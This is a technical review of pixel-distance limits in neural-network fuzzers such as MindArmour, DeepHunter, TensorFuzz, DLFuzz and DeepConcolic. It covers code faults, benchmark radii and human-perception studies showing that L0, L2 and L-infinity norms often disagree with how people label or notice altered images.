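MindArmour compares each mutant with its immediate parent, the image the fuzzer has just taken from the pool, rather than with a reference image as DeepHunter does. The fuzzer can't compare the mutant with the original seed because it stores only the pixels, the label and a marker for earlier affine steps for each image in the pool.

At present this hardly matters, because the reversed comparison lets a single mutation change the whole image. It would matter if someone corrected the comparison, because the limits would then apply to each generation separately. The failing "3" in *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* went through 14 mutations. If each could change 15 new pixels, 210 pixels could change in all, or 27% of the image.

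Another mistake in the code makes long chains more likely. A mutant returns to the pool if it raises neuron coverage, a measure of how much of the neurons' range of activity the tests have reached. For one version of this measure, the developers intended to require a minimum gain (0.001 with their example settings). But the line that should select this minimum compares the coverage object with a true-or-false value. The two never match, so the minimum is always zero and a mutant returns to the pool after any gain, however small.

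Each mutant also inherits its parent's label, and the fuzzer computes the network's accuracy from those labels even if a chain of small changes has altered what the image shows. `SensitivityMaximizingFuzzer` doesn't accumulate changes across rounds because it restarts from the original seeds each time.

### Moved images and gradient-based attacks

MindArmour keeps DeepHunter's cap of one affine transformation per chain, but it applies the pixel limits directly to the moved image, as Algorithm 2 in DeepHunter's preprint does if read literally. The reversed comparison (">") accepts shifted digits because so many of their pixels have changed. Correcting the comparison alone would therefore remove almost all translation, rotation, scaling and shearing from tests on digits, and a user might notice only that the network's accuracy had risen.

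MindArmour also uses three mutations that DeepHunter lacks, all taken from research on adversarial examples. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes pixel values by a fixed step in the directions that most increase the network's error. These attacks leave every pixel in place, so a limit on pixel changes suits them better than it suits rotations. But the documentation's example uses FGSM steps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the full range, or 51, 76.5 and 102 levels. A working limit of "below 51" would reject full steps of all three sizes.

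The code also treats an attack like an affine transformation. After one FGSM step, an image can go through only pixel-value transformations, so the fuzzer never rotates an image it has already attacked. This restriction explains why MindSpore's tutorial *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing* requires users to include at least one pixel-value method. Without one, the program would search forever for a permitted mutation after the first rotation or attack.

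### The reuse of 0.02 and 0.2

MindArmour includes no explanation for either threshold. Both are constants inside the function, so users have to edit the library to set a tighter limit for digits or a looser one for photographs. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* also adopted DeepHunter's limits.

DeepHunter's results cannot justify the values in MindArmour. The 98% validity ratio that Xie and colleagues reported came from their whole mutation strategy, which includes the fixed reference image. If a tool compares each mutant with its parent instead, 0.2 limits the change in each generation but not the total change. Anyone who copies the two numbers into a different design needs to check again how often people still give the mutants their original label.

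### Tests that would expose the faults

A version that corrects the comparison, the scale, the subtraction and the counting fits in a few lines of Python. Here `top` is the highest possible pixel value, and colour images store their channels first, as MindSpore's do:

```python
def accepts(reference, mutant, top=255):
    change = np.abs(reference.astype(float) - mutant.astype(float))
    pixels = change.max(axis=0) if change.ndim == 3 else change
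    changed = np.count_nonzero(pixels > top / 510)   # half a grey level
    return changed < 0.02 * pixels.size or change.max() < 0.2 * top
```

The fuzzer must also store a reference image for each chain, pass it to this function, and exempt affine steps from the check while moving the reference in the same way. The following tests cover both the function and the fuzzer around it. The last column gives the result if a developer changes only ">" to "<" in MindArmour's code:

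| Test | Correct result | MindArmour now | Only ">" corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with one pixel changed by 60 | accept | reject | accept |
| Digit with black and white inverted | reject | accept | reject |
| The same inverted digit, scaled to 0 to 1 | reject | accept | accept |
| Grey 8-bit image, every pixel one level brighter | accept | accept | reject |
| CIFAR-10 picture, 30 red values changed by 255 | reject | reject | accept |
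| Black background raised by 40 levels, twice in a row | reject the second step | accept both | accept both |
| White digit moved sideways by one pixel | accept | accept | reject |

The fourth test assumes both images are passed as unsigned integers. The sixth and seventh tests have to run through the fuzzer, because a function given only two images cannot determine whether one is the original seed or whether the picture has moved.

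MindArmour's current code passes the fourth, fifth and seventh tests only because its reversed comparison hides the other faults. Correcting only the comparison makes the first two tests pass and those three fail.

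## TensorFuzz, DLFuzz, DeepConcolic and HDTest: limits on a single distance

DeepHunter's rule combines L0 with L-infinity, but many testing tools measure one distance at a time, and the choice varies between tools. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) compare five tools that between them use L0, L1, L-infinity and the Jaccard distance, which is based on how much two sets overlap. They add that nobody has settled which distance is best.

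The tools also use the distance in different ways. TensorFuzz and HDTest keep every mutant within a fixed limit. DLFuzz uses its limit to decide which mutants to alter further. DeepConcolic, the tool by Sun and colleagues, looks for new test images that differ as little as possible from old ones.

### Keeping mutants close to the seed

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes a fuzzer that alters images only by adding random noise. It puts a mutant in the pool if the network's internal values, often only the final scores, are not close to those from any earlier image. Users can cap the L-infinity distance between a mutant and its original seed. Because noise doesn't move pixels, TensorFuzz doesn't need a changing reference image like DeepHunter's.

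Odena and Goodfellow used the L-infinity limit to compare two versions of a digit classifier. They trained it with 32-bit numbers, then cut those numbers to 16 bits, as developers do to fit a network on a phone. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. With the limit set to 0.4, the fuzzer found images on which they disagreed for 70% of the seeds tried. Adding random noise without guidance from the network's internal values produced no new disagreements in the same number of mutations.

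TensorFuzz justifies its limit by saying that images near a seed nearly always show one clear digit, and that a disagreement over "garbage data" is less interesting. It doesn't explain the choice of 0.4 or state the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 102 grey levels, so a white stroke could darken and its black background lighten until only 51 levels separate them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the limit is only 51 levels.

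Testers don't need to limit pixel changes when they are looking for an output that would be wrong for any image. In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately built a classifier with an unsafe calculation and searched for images that made it return one such output, "not a number". The fuzzer found one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.

*DeepEvolution* later also compared 32-bit and 16-bit networks. In that test, TensorFuzz found 8 disagreements from 50 seeds and 17 from 100. Those disagreements came from at most 17% of the seeds, compared with 70% in the original experiment. DeepEvolution's seven search methods found 24 to 71 disagreements from the 50 seeds and 66 to 136 from the 100, with the same number of test images. These methods also change brightness, contrast, blur and position, and they filter by SSIM, so their higher counts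 are weak evidence about the choice of limit.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, search for the same kind of disagreement, but their algorithm has no distance check and only clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255. Their tool found a disagreement for every seed on all 21 pairs of networks. Each disagreement proves that the two versions differ, but a developer may not care if the image is no longer recognisable.

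HDTest discards mutants that exceed a distance limit. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) built it for a hyperdimensional classifier, which is not a neural network. This classifier turns each image into a very long list of 1s and −1s and picks the label whose stored list is most similar. Like DLFuzz, HDTest counts a failure when the predicted label changes. If the label stays the same, HDTest keeps the three mutants whose lists are least similar to the original label's stored list and mutates those. Users can set their own limit. Ma and colleagues give L2 < 1 as an example, which they say keeps the changes within an "invisible" range.

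Ma and colleagues generated 1,000 failing digits with each type of mutation. The distances are averages over the failing images:

| Mutation | L1 | L2 | Rounds needed | Seconds per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.91 | 0.38 | 1.46 | 173 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.09 | 12.18 | 228 |
| Noise in one row or column | 9.45 | 0.65 | 7.94 | 114 |
| Shift | 10.19 | 0.68 | 4.25 | 88 |

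Random noise needed about eight times as many rounds as Gaussian noise but ended about four times closer to the seed in L2. HDTest stops at the first failure, so the distances depend on the size of each step as well as on the limit.

Shifted digits have the largest distances, although a shift only moves the picture. Ma and colleagues therefore call L1 and L2 "not meaningful" for judging this mutation. They still report these distances, marked with an asterisk, but offer no other measure for shifts.

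The limit of 1 is hard to reuse because Ma and colleagues call their distances "normalized" without defining the scale. It can't be the usual scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, changing one pixel from black to white gives an L2 of 1, and shifting a digit changes many pixels that much, but the average L2 for shifts is only 0.68. If the limit uses the same scale as the averages, a typical shifted digit falls within the limit. Ma and colleagues show sample images but don't report having people check whether the digits kept their labels.

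### A limit on what to mutate next

DLFuzz, the tool by Guo and colleagues, changes pixels in the direction that best serves two goals at once. It tries to raise the scores of the four labels that come after the network's current answer while lowering the score of that answer, and it tries to activate ten chosen neurons. In simplified form, it maximises

(sum of the four rival scores) − (score of the current answer) + λ × (sum of the ten neurons' outputs)

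where λ sets the weight of the second goal. After each small step, DLFuzz measures an L2-type distance between the mutant and the original image. If the mutant activates enough new neurons and the distance is below 0.02, DLFuzz adds it to the list of images to mutate further. Guo and colleagues chose a small limit "to ensure the imperceptibility" of the changes.

The algorithm does not apply this 0.02 limit to failures. It records any mutant that changes the network's answer, however far the mutant is from the original. Most of the failing digit images exceed the limit. For two of the digit networks, the failing images had average distances of about 0.27 and 0.28, roughly fourteen times the limit. On ImageNet photographs, the averages were between 0.010 and 0.017, which is below the limit.

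The best evidence that DLFuzz's failures are real is therefore Guo and colleagues' inspection of all 366 failing images, although they were judging their own tool. They compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore, an earlier tool that needs several networks for the same task, and report that DLFuzz found over four times as many failures with changes about 90% smaller. They also suggest that a higher limit would keep more mutants for further rounds, but don't report trying one.

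The limit of 0.02 does not correspond to a fixed number of grey levels. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the distance formula instead of printing it, so a tester who wants to reuse the limit has to get the formula from that paper or from their code.

### Searching for the smallest change

DeepConcolic uses concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic": a tool first runs a program on real inputs, then reasons about its formulas to find an input that would make it behave differently. For a neural network, Sun and colleagues proceed as follows:

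1. Choose a goal, such as activating a neuron that no test image has activated yet.
2. Run the network on the existing test images and pick the one that comes closest to the goal.
3. Compute a new image that reaches the goal and differs as little as possible from the chosen one.
4. Keep the new image only if it is within a set distance of an image with a known label.
5. Compare the network's answer with its answer for the nearest labelled image. If the two differ, count a failure.

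Step 3 relies on a property of the networks that Sun and colleagues test. Each neuron either passes on its weighted input or outputs zero. If the tool fixes which neurons are on and which are off, every value in the network becomes a linear function of the pixels. The search is then a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. For L-infinity, the tool minimises a number q under the conditions

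x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ q and xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ q for every pixel i

where x is the chosen image and x′ the new one, together with the conditions on the neurons. L2 does not fit because it contains squares. L0 does not fit either, and Sun and colleagues use a slower general search for it. That search was so slow that they left out one of their three types of goal for L0.

This procedure finds the smallest change that reaches a new goal inside the network, and some of the resulting images happen to make the network fail. The distance of such a failure is an upper bound on the smallest failing change, because a closer failure may exist that activates no new neuron. The bound is exact only when the change is the smallest possible, which is one grey level or one pixel.

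DeepConcolic also has an ordinary limit. Sun and colleagues collected failures only up to an L-infinity of 0.3, which is about 76 levels, or an L0 of 100 pixels. They give no reason for either figure. Their results list the share of failures and the smallest failing change:

| Goal | Distance | MNIST: failures | MNIST: smallest | CIFAR-10: failures | CIFAR-10: smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
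| Activate each neuron | L-infinity | 13.93% | 1 level | 0.79% | 1 level |
| Show that one neuron switches another | L-infinity | 0.02% | 31 levels | 0.36% | 1 level |
| Push neurons beyond their usual range | L-infinity | 0.20% | 21 levels | 7.71% | 3 levels |
| Activate each neuron | L0 | 0.53% | 1 pixel | 5.59% | 1 pixel |
| Push neurons beyond their usual range | L0 | 0.09% | 1 pixel | 4.13% | 1 pixel |

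The choice of distance greatly affects the results. When the goal was to activate each neuron, replacing L-infinity with L0 cut the share of failures on digits by a factor of about 26 but raised it sevenfold on CIFAR-10. A tester who used only one distance would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which network fails more often. Sun and colleagues recommend trying several distances.

DeepConcolic is slow. Sun and colleagues allowed it up to 12 hours, while DeepXplore finished in seconds, though with lower neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, finds that concolic testing relies on a shallow picture of what a network does because its goals concern only neuron activation.

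### What a filter and an objective tell a tester

A filter gives the tester a count of failures within one chosen limit. A search for the smallest failing change gives a distance for each seed, so the tester can choose the limit afterwards. Suppose the smallest failing changes for five seeds are 3, 7, 20, 45 and 90 levels. A limit of 8 levels covers two failures, and a limit of 50 covers four. A fuzzer with its limit at 50 would report at most four failing seeds, and the tester couldn't tell from that count that two of them fail after changes too small to see.

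None of the papers on the four tools recounts the errors under a different limit, but the smallest distances that Sun and colleagues report partly show what would change. With a limit of 8 levels instead of 76, two of their three L-infinity runs on digits would have found no failures, because the nearest were 21 and 31 levels away. All three runs on CIFAR-10 would still have found some.

Researchers who study attacks do vary the limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) repeats an attack with different limits, using a binary search to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. It then plots the attack's success rate against the limit. A tester could do the same with a fuzzer, but would need several runs per seed.

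Small failing changes are also the most convincing, because a picture changed by one grey level or one pixel clearly still shows the same thing. If the change is 70 levels, someone has to check. But the closest failure is not always the most useful to a tester. Tian and colleagues slightly changed images of digits to make 10,000 that fool a network, then gave them to a compressed copy of that network. On average, the two versions disagreed on only 18.6 of them. The rest exposed weaknesses that both versions share, which doesn't help a developer who wants to know what compression has broken.

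### Fifty-one levels for a filter, eight for an attack

Researchers who train networks to withstand attacks compare them on RobustBench, a public ranking. It runs a standard set of attacks on each network and counts how many images the network still labels correctly. The attacks may change an image only within a set distance, called the radius. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, studies all 186 networks in four of its rankings and gives the radius for each. The table sets them beside the limits of the testing tools:

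| Tool or benchmark | Distance | Limit | In grey levels or pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | L-infinity | 0.4 | 102 levels on a 0–1 scale, 51 on a −1 to 1 scale |
| DeepConcolic | L-infinity | 0.3 | 76 levels |
| DeepHunter's rule with MindArmour's values | L-infinity | below 0.2 × 255 | below 51 levels |
| Attack benchmark, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 levels |
| Attack benchmark, ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 levels |
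| Attack benchmark, CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 127 levels in one colour value, or about 2 in all of them |
| HDTest (example) | L2 | below 1 | scale not defined |
| DLFuzz (for further mutation) | L2-type | below 0.02 | depends on the formula |
| DeepConcolic | L0 | 100 pixels | 13% of an MNIST digit, 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture |

With MindArmour's 51 levels, DeepHunter's rule is about six times as loose as the benchmark for CIFAR-10 and almost thirteen times as loose as the benchmark for ImageNet.

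An attack needs much smaller pixel changes than a fuzzer because it calculates the most damaging direction for every pixel. In an early version of the ranking, from 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0.00% of those attacked with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Even the 98 specially trained networks that Bunzel counts in this ranking average only 53% on attacked pictures. With a radius of 51 levels, most networks would probably score close to zero and the ranking would no longer separate them. A fuzzer that brightens or blurs pictures at random would find very few failures within 8 levels.

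The two limits also serve different purposes. A benchmark counts every changed answer within the radius as an error, so the original label must stay correct for every possible image within the radius, including the worst one an attacker can construct. This fails at 51 levels, where a faint picture can fade to plain grey. A test filter deals only with the mutants its fuzzer produces. Brightening a clear photograph by 40 levels does not alter what it shows, even if a carefully chosen change of the same size could.

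For this reason, a tester shouldn't copy the limit of 8 levels into a fuzzer, or defend a limit of 51 because benchmarks also use L-infinity. If a tester adds gradient-based mutations, as MindArmour allows, to a fuzzer whose limit was meant for brightness and blur, that limit may be far too loose for the new mutations.

### One pixel from black to white

DeepConcolic found failures on both digits and CIFAR-10 pictures after changing a single pixel. An L0 limit permits such a change however large it is. An L-infinity limit of 8 levels permits it only if the pixel hardly changes. The L2 limit of 0.5 also rules out large single-pixel changes, because turning one colour value from 0 to 255 already gives an L2 of 1. A network can therefore do well in these rankings without being tested on a picture with one white speck, which a faulty sensor element or a grain of dust could produce in a real camera.

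L1 lies between the two kinds of limit. It caps the total change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over the whole picture. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) examines this question using a test set-up that includes six ordinary classifiers and four trained to resist attacks: one against L1 attacks, two against L-infinity attacks, and one against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. This range matters because a network trained under one limit may still be weak under another.

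A generous L0 limit has the opposite weakness, because it allows changes large enough to alter the digit itself. Under DeepConcolic's limit of 100 pixels, a tester could draw a white bar 20 pixels high and 5 wide, about the size of a handwritten "1", or erase a "1" that was already there. Sharif and colleagues changed people's minds about a digit by altering only about a third as many pixels. A tester therefore can't safely count failures near 100 pixels without looking at the images, as they could with one-pixel failures.

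## Experiments with people: where pixel norms and human judgement disagree

Testers who limit pixel changes assume that mutants within the limit keep the seed's label and that little is lost by discarding the rest. Researchers have checked both assumptions by asking people to label altered images, to stop a change as soon as they notice it, or to pick the altered images that look most like the original. Neither assumption holds in general, although the number of errors depends heavily on how the images were made.

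### A digit moved by one pixel

Take a simple "1" in a 28 × 28 image, a white bar 20 pixels high and 4 wide on a black background. Moving it one pixel to the right has the same effect on each of the 20 rows it crosses:

```
before     0     0   255   255   255   255     0     0
after      0     0     0   255   255   255   255     0
change     0     0  -255     0     0     0  +255     0
```

Moving the "1" sideways by one pixel changes two pixels in each of its 20 rows, so L0 = 2 × 20 = 40. These pixels switch between black and white, so L-infinity = 255, the highest possible value. A tester could also turn the "1" into a "7" by adding a bar 8 pixels wide and 3 high beside its top. That changes only 24 pixels, so by L0 the "7" is closer to the seed than the shifted "1" is. L-infinity is 255 in both cases.

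The strokes of real MNIST digits have grey edges. If the outer columns of the bar have the value 128, the move changes four pixels in each row, by 127 or 128 levels each. L0 doubles to 80 and L-infinity halves to 128. In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looks for the closest pair of different digits in MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair by L0 is a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. The grey-edged "1" differs from its own shifted copy in 80 pixels, which is more than the 3 differs from the 7.

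L0 also depends on the direction of the strokes. If the original bar lies flat, like the top of a wide "7", the same sideways move changes two pixels in each of four rows. L0 is then 8, and DeepHunter's rule with MindArmour's values accepts the result because the rule lets 15 pixels change by any amount. Once the upright bar has moved four pixels, it no longer overlaps its old position, so L0 reaches 160 and stays there however much further the bar moves. L-infinity reaches its maximum after the first pixel of movement, so neither distance measures how far a digit has moved.

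The same happens with colour pictures. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two CIFAR-sized pictures from earlier work, a dog and a horse, each slightly shifted or rotated. People can still recognise the animals, but a network labels the dog a cat and the horse a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ from the original, and the largest change is at least 87% of the full range. A pixel limit would discard both pictures, although they expose real errors. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, attributes this disagreement to norms weighting all pixels equally, while people rely more on some, such as those that form edges.

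Pixel limits can also discard good tests in which nothing in the image has moved. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) describes a study in which 60 people labelled 200 images, some of them real pictures that a generative model had altered to fool a classifier. The altered pictures had an average L2 distance of 0.68 from the originals, 36% above the usual benchmark limit of 0.5, but people labelled 94% of them correctly.

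### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues describe the two errors in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A distance of at most ε is *necessary* for similarity if every similar-looking image is within that distance, and *sufficient* if every image within that distance looks similar. The shifted dog shows that a small distance isn't necessary. An image within the limit that people take for something else would show that it isn't sufficient. In a test filter, an unnecessary condition causes false rejections and an insufficient one causes false acceptances.

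Combining two limits does not necessarily help. Sharif and colleagues point out that joining insufficient conditions with "or" produces another insufficient condition, and joining unnecessary conditions with "and" produces another unnecessary one. DeepHunter's rule uses "or", so it accepts every bad mutant that either of its limits would accept alone.

### Labels for images within the limit

To test whether a small distance is enough to make two pictures perceptually similar, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Separate groups saw the unaltered pictures, versions altered to fool only a network, and versions altered to fool people as well. The researchers asked for labels rather than similarity ratings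 because pictures can be similar in many ways. If two groups labelled versions of a picture differently, those versions could not be perceptually alike.

For the L0 experiment, the researchers used 75 handwritten digits. An algorithm made the versions that fool only the network, changing 4.90% of the pixels on average. A team member made the others by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48%, or about 35 pixels.

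For L2 and L-infinity, they used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and made both altered versions with gradient-based searches at the same distance from the original. They steered one search towards pictures with a high SSIM score, which is meant to indicate that two images look alike, and the other towards pictures with a low score. The table shows how often participants gave the correct original label:

| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
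|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, or about 25 levels (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People clearly saw the hand-edited digits as different digits. They chose the original label only 3% of the time, while random guessing among ten labels would give 10%. They were nearly as confident as the group shown unaltered digits (4.19 against 4.47). By majority vote, none of the 75 digits kept its original label.

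The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Confidence fell to about 3 in both studies, so some participants may have seen another object while others guessed at a picture they couldn't make out. A tester would treat a picture that looks like another object as valid but relabelled, and an unrecognisable one as invalid. The studies can't separate the two cases because participants had to choose one of the ten labels. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a newer design that solves this by adding a "Cannot tell" answer. It also uses pictures with random noise as a control, so researchers can compare the effects of different kinds of change.

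The L-infinity study is the most relevant to fuzzing. Its limit of 25 levels is half MindArmour's, yet accuracy was 79% for one set of pictures and 36% for the other at the same distance. The difference came from which pixels changed and in which direction, and L-infinity measures neither. The L2 study is less relevant to current practice. Its distance of 6 is twelve times the benchmark limit of 0.5 and corresponds to changing every colour value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues chose it because they found no established limit for imperceptible changes.

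The researchers deliberately made the last set of images misleading, so the 3% does not mean that 97% of a fuzzer's mutants lose their label. Sharif and colleagues make a similar point about earlier attacks, whose changes may well be imperceptible because the method of producing them imposes its own restrictions. A fuzzer that only adds random specks will rarely draw a convincing new digit, so the choice of mutation does more to preserve the label than the limit does.

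### Turning a 3 into a 5

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, automated much of the editing that Sharif's team had done by hand. They wanted small changes that alter the digit people see but leave a network's answer the same. Their method for L0 works roughly as follows:

1. Take a seed, such as an 8, and collect training images of all the other digits.
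2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images within set limits, and choose the one closest to the seed.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the full range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters into the seed.
5. Use a generative model of digits to score how well each result passes for the new digit, and keep the best one.

Leaving out unnecessary clusters halves L0 on average. In one example, changing 20 pixels (2.6% of the image) turns a 3 into a 5. The L-infinity method is simpler. It chooses a suitable target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a seed showing a 1, and moves every pixel as far towards the target as the limit allows.

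Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new one. They also tested 50 digits that one of them had edited by hand:

| Images | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% relabelled | – |
| L0, 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% | – |
| L-infinity of 0.3 (76 levels) | 21% | 26% |
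| L-infinity of 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

The L0 figure may be slightly too high. The paper reports that 55 of the 100 digits got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no agreement, but these counts add up to 107. If the last two counts are right, the first should be 48.

DeepConcolic also uses an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and its L0 limit is nearly four times the 26 pixels needed here. The gap between 37% and 88% at 0.4 shows that the automatic method missed many possible label changes, so its success rates understate how often labels can be changed within a given limit. DeepHunter's rule with MindArmour's values is stricter and would reject a typical successful L0 example, which changes more than 15 pixels by large amounts.

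A tester who assumes the old label still applies will count some correct answers as failures and some wrong answers as passes. On the L0 images that people relabelled, an ordinary network gave the same new label as people 80% of the time, and the tester would record all those answers as failures. A network designed to withstand L0 changes agreed with people only 38% of the time, and the tester would record a pass whenever the network gave the old label. The test could therefore rank this network above the ordinary one, even though it agreed with people less often.

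The same problem affects mathematical guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to give the correct original label for 87% of the MNIST test images after any change up to an L-infinity of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered images at that distance, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited images, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is often wrong once the change reaches 0.4.

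Ordinary test images don't reveal this rigidity. MNIST digits are so tidy that crude features work well on them. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. A network can rely on such features, score well on held-out digits, and still miss the few pixels that turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no easily built distance can fix this. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image with the seed's label is closer to the seed than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect digit classifier by keeping one example of each digit and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task the tester wants to check. A tester can still look for a distance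 that makes fewer mistakes.

### The point at which people notice a change

People usually notice a change to a picture long before they would label it differently. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied the point at which people first notice a change, which psychologists call the just noticeable difference. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and the rest gave either no evidence for the choice or no reason for it.

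Sen and colleagues tested the usual assumption that some Lp norm matches human perception. Their version was generous, allowing any value of p and a different threshold for each picture. If it is true, people should notice a change exactly when its Lp distance reaches that picture's threshold.

Participants started from a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Pressing the right arrow key made a change one step stronger, and pressing the left arrow key undid a step. They submitted the picture when the change became just noticeable. Each participant did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. In four extra trials, heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20, and the researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of it every time.

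Eight of the ten changes had a special form. The computer selected a fixed set of s colour values and moved each of them by the same number of levels, a, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The formula for Lp then simplifies:

(aᵖ + aᵖ + … + aᵖ)^(1/p) = (s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If two changes to the same photograph affect equally many values, s^(1/p) is the same for both. Every norm therefore predicts that people will notice them at the same a, so the researchers could test all the norms together without knowing p or the threshold. The prediction failed in both of these comparisons, each with 288 changed values:

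| Photograph | Values changed | Median level at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of 288 random pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red values of 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 random pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 random pixels | 31 |

People look at eyes, but norms don't depend on where people look. In a third comparison, participants noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but needed 9.5 levels when the same kind of change covered the whole picture. By any norm, the change to the smaller area should not be easier to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

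Each of the common norms also failed on its own. On the cat, participants noticed a block of 8 × 12 pixels at a median of 35 levels and one of 101 × 101 at a median of 12, although the two medians should be the same if L-infinity matched human judgement. Participants noticed changes of very different sizes once they were strong enough, although under L0 only the number of changed values should matter. The median L1 distance at which a change became just noticeable was about 120 times as large for one change to the panda as for another.

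SSIM, the earth mover's distance (the cost of turning one image's distribution of values into the other's) and distances between a network's internal values did no better than the pixel norms. All three gave significantly different results for changes that people found equally noticeable. On the macaw, the median distance between internal values was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a gradient-based attack. L3, the norm with p = 3, was the best approximation because it varied least across the just noticeable pictures, but it still varied a lot, and the tests rejected it along with every other norm.

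These results weaken Sharif and colleagues' suggestion that a separate threshold for each image might prevent perceptible changes. Sen and colleagues allowed each photograph its own threshold, but the norms still failed because two changes to the same photograph became noticeable at different distances.

Testers can use the study to judge whether people notice changes, but it is of little use for judging whether a label still holds, since a cat with odd red dots around its eyes is still a cat. The study shows that a limit of 51 levels cannot keep changes imperceptible, because participants noticed a change to the whole panda picture at less than a fifth of that. Participants could go back to the original at any time, so someone who saw only the altered picture would probably notice less.

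### Picking the five closest images

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people rank images as part of a search for images that a network gets wrong. The search, described in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, needs only a choice of the best few candidates in each round, so it can use either a norm or a person's judgement.

To compare pixel norms with human judgement, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 students and researchers ten source pictures from CIFAR-10 and a collection of road signs. For each source, participants saw up to 20 altered versions that had fooled a network and picked the five closest to it. The researchers then measured how far each person's choices were from the group's average choices. This distance was 0.73, which works out to people sharing about 4.3 of their five picks with one another. For the five closest images by L1, the distance was 1.18, or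 about 3.8 shared picks.

L1 therefore agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, but it still matched their choices reasonably well. Two random selections of five images from 20 would share only 1.25 on average, although chance agreement was higher where fewer than 20 images had fooled the network. The images came from a search that human choices had already guided for three rounds, which may have removed the most obvious differences. The experiment compared people only with L1, so it doesn't show how L0 or L-infinity would have ranked the same images.

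Elsewhere in the paper, a small L1 distance was misleading. Noise made one altered stop sign look fuzzy, even though its colour values differed from the original's by only about 4% of the full range on average. In response, Salamati and colleagues also tried darkening the red, green and blue channels of the whole picture.

### The case for keeping pixel norms

A computer can calculate a pixel norm almost instantly, which matters because a search may compare thousands of images. Salamati and colleagues acknowledge that asking a person each time is impractical. Norms are also reproducible, since any laboratory with the same images and pixel scale will get the same number, while groups of people may disagree. They can be used in proofs too, because an L-infinity limit can be written as simple inequalities, as in DeepConcolic, whereas a condition like "a person would still see a 5" cannot.

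Goodfellow calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically" and argues that some are better than others for deciding when one image's label also applies to another. In his example, L0, L1 and L2 all place a digit closer to images of other digits than to a noisy copy of itself, so he prefers L-infinity. He admits that uniform noise makes the other norms look bad and that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

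An older argument for L-infinity is that digital devices round measurements, so they cannot register very small changes to a pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of this norm "reasonable but arbitrary", since people also respond to how many pixels change. The argument is also much too narrow for testing, because rounding only hides differences smaller than one level and doesn't justify ignoring changes of 8 or 51 levels.

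The experiments affect what a tester can conclude from a given limit, but not how much computation norms require, whether their results are reproducible, or whether a proof about pixel distances is true. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits than theirs might make it impossible to fool people, but warn that attacks might then find no failures in the network either.

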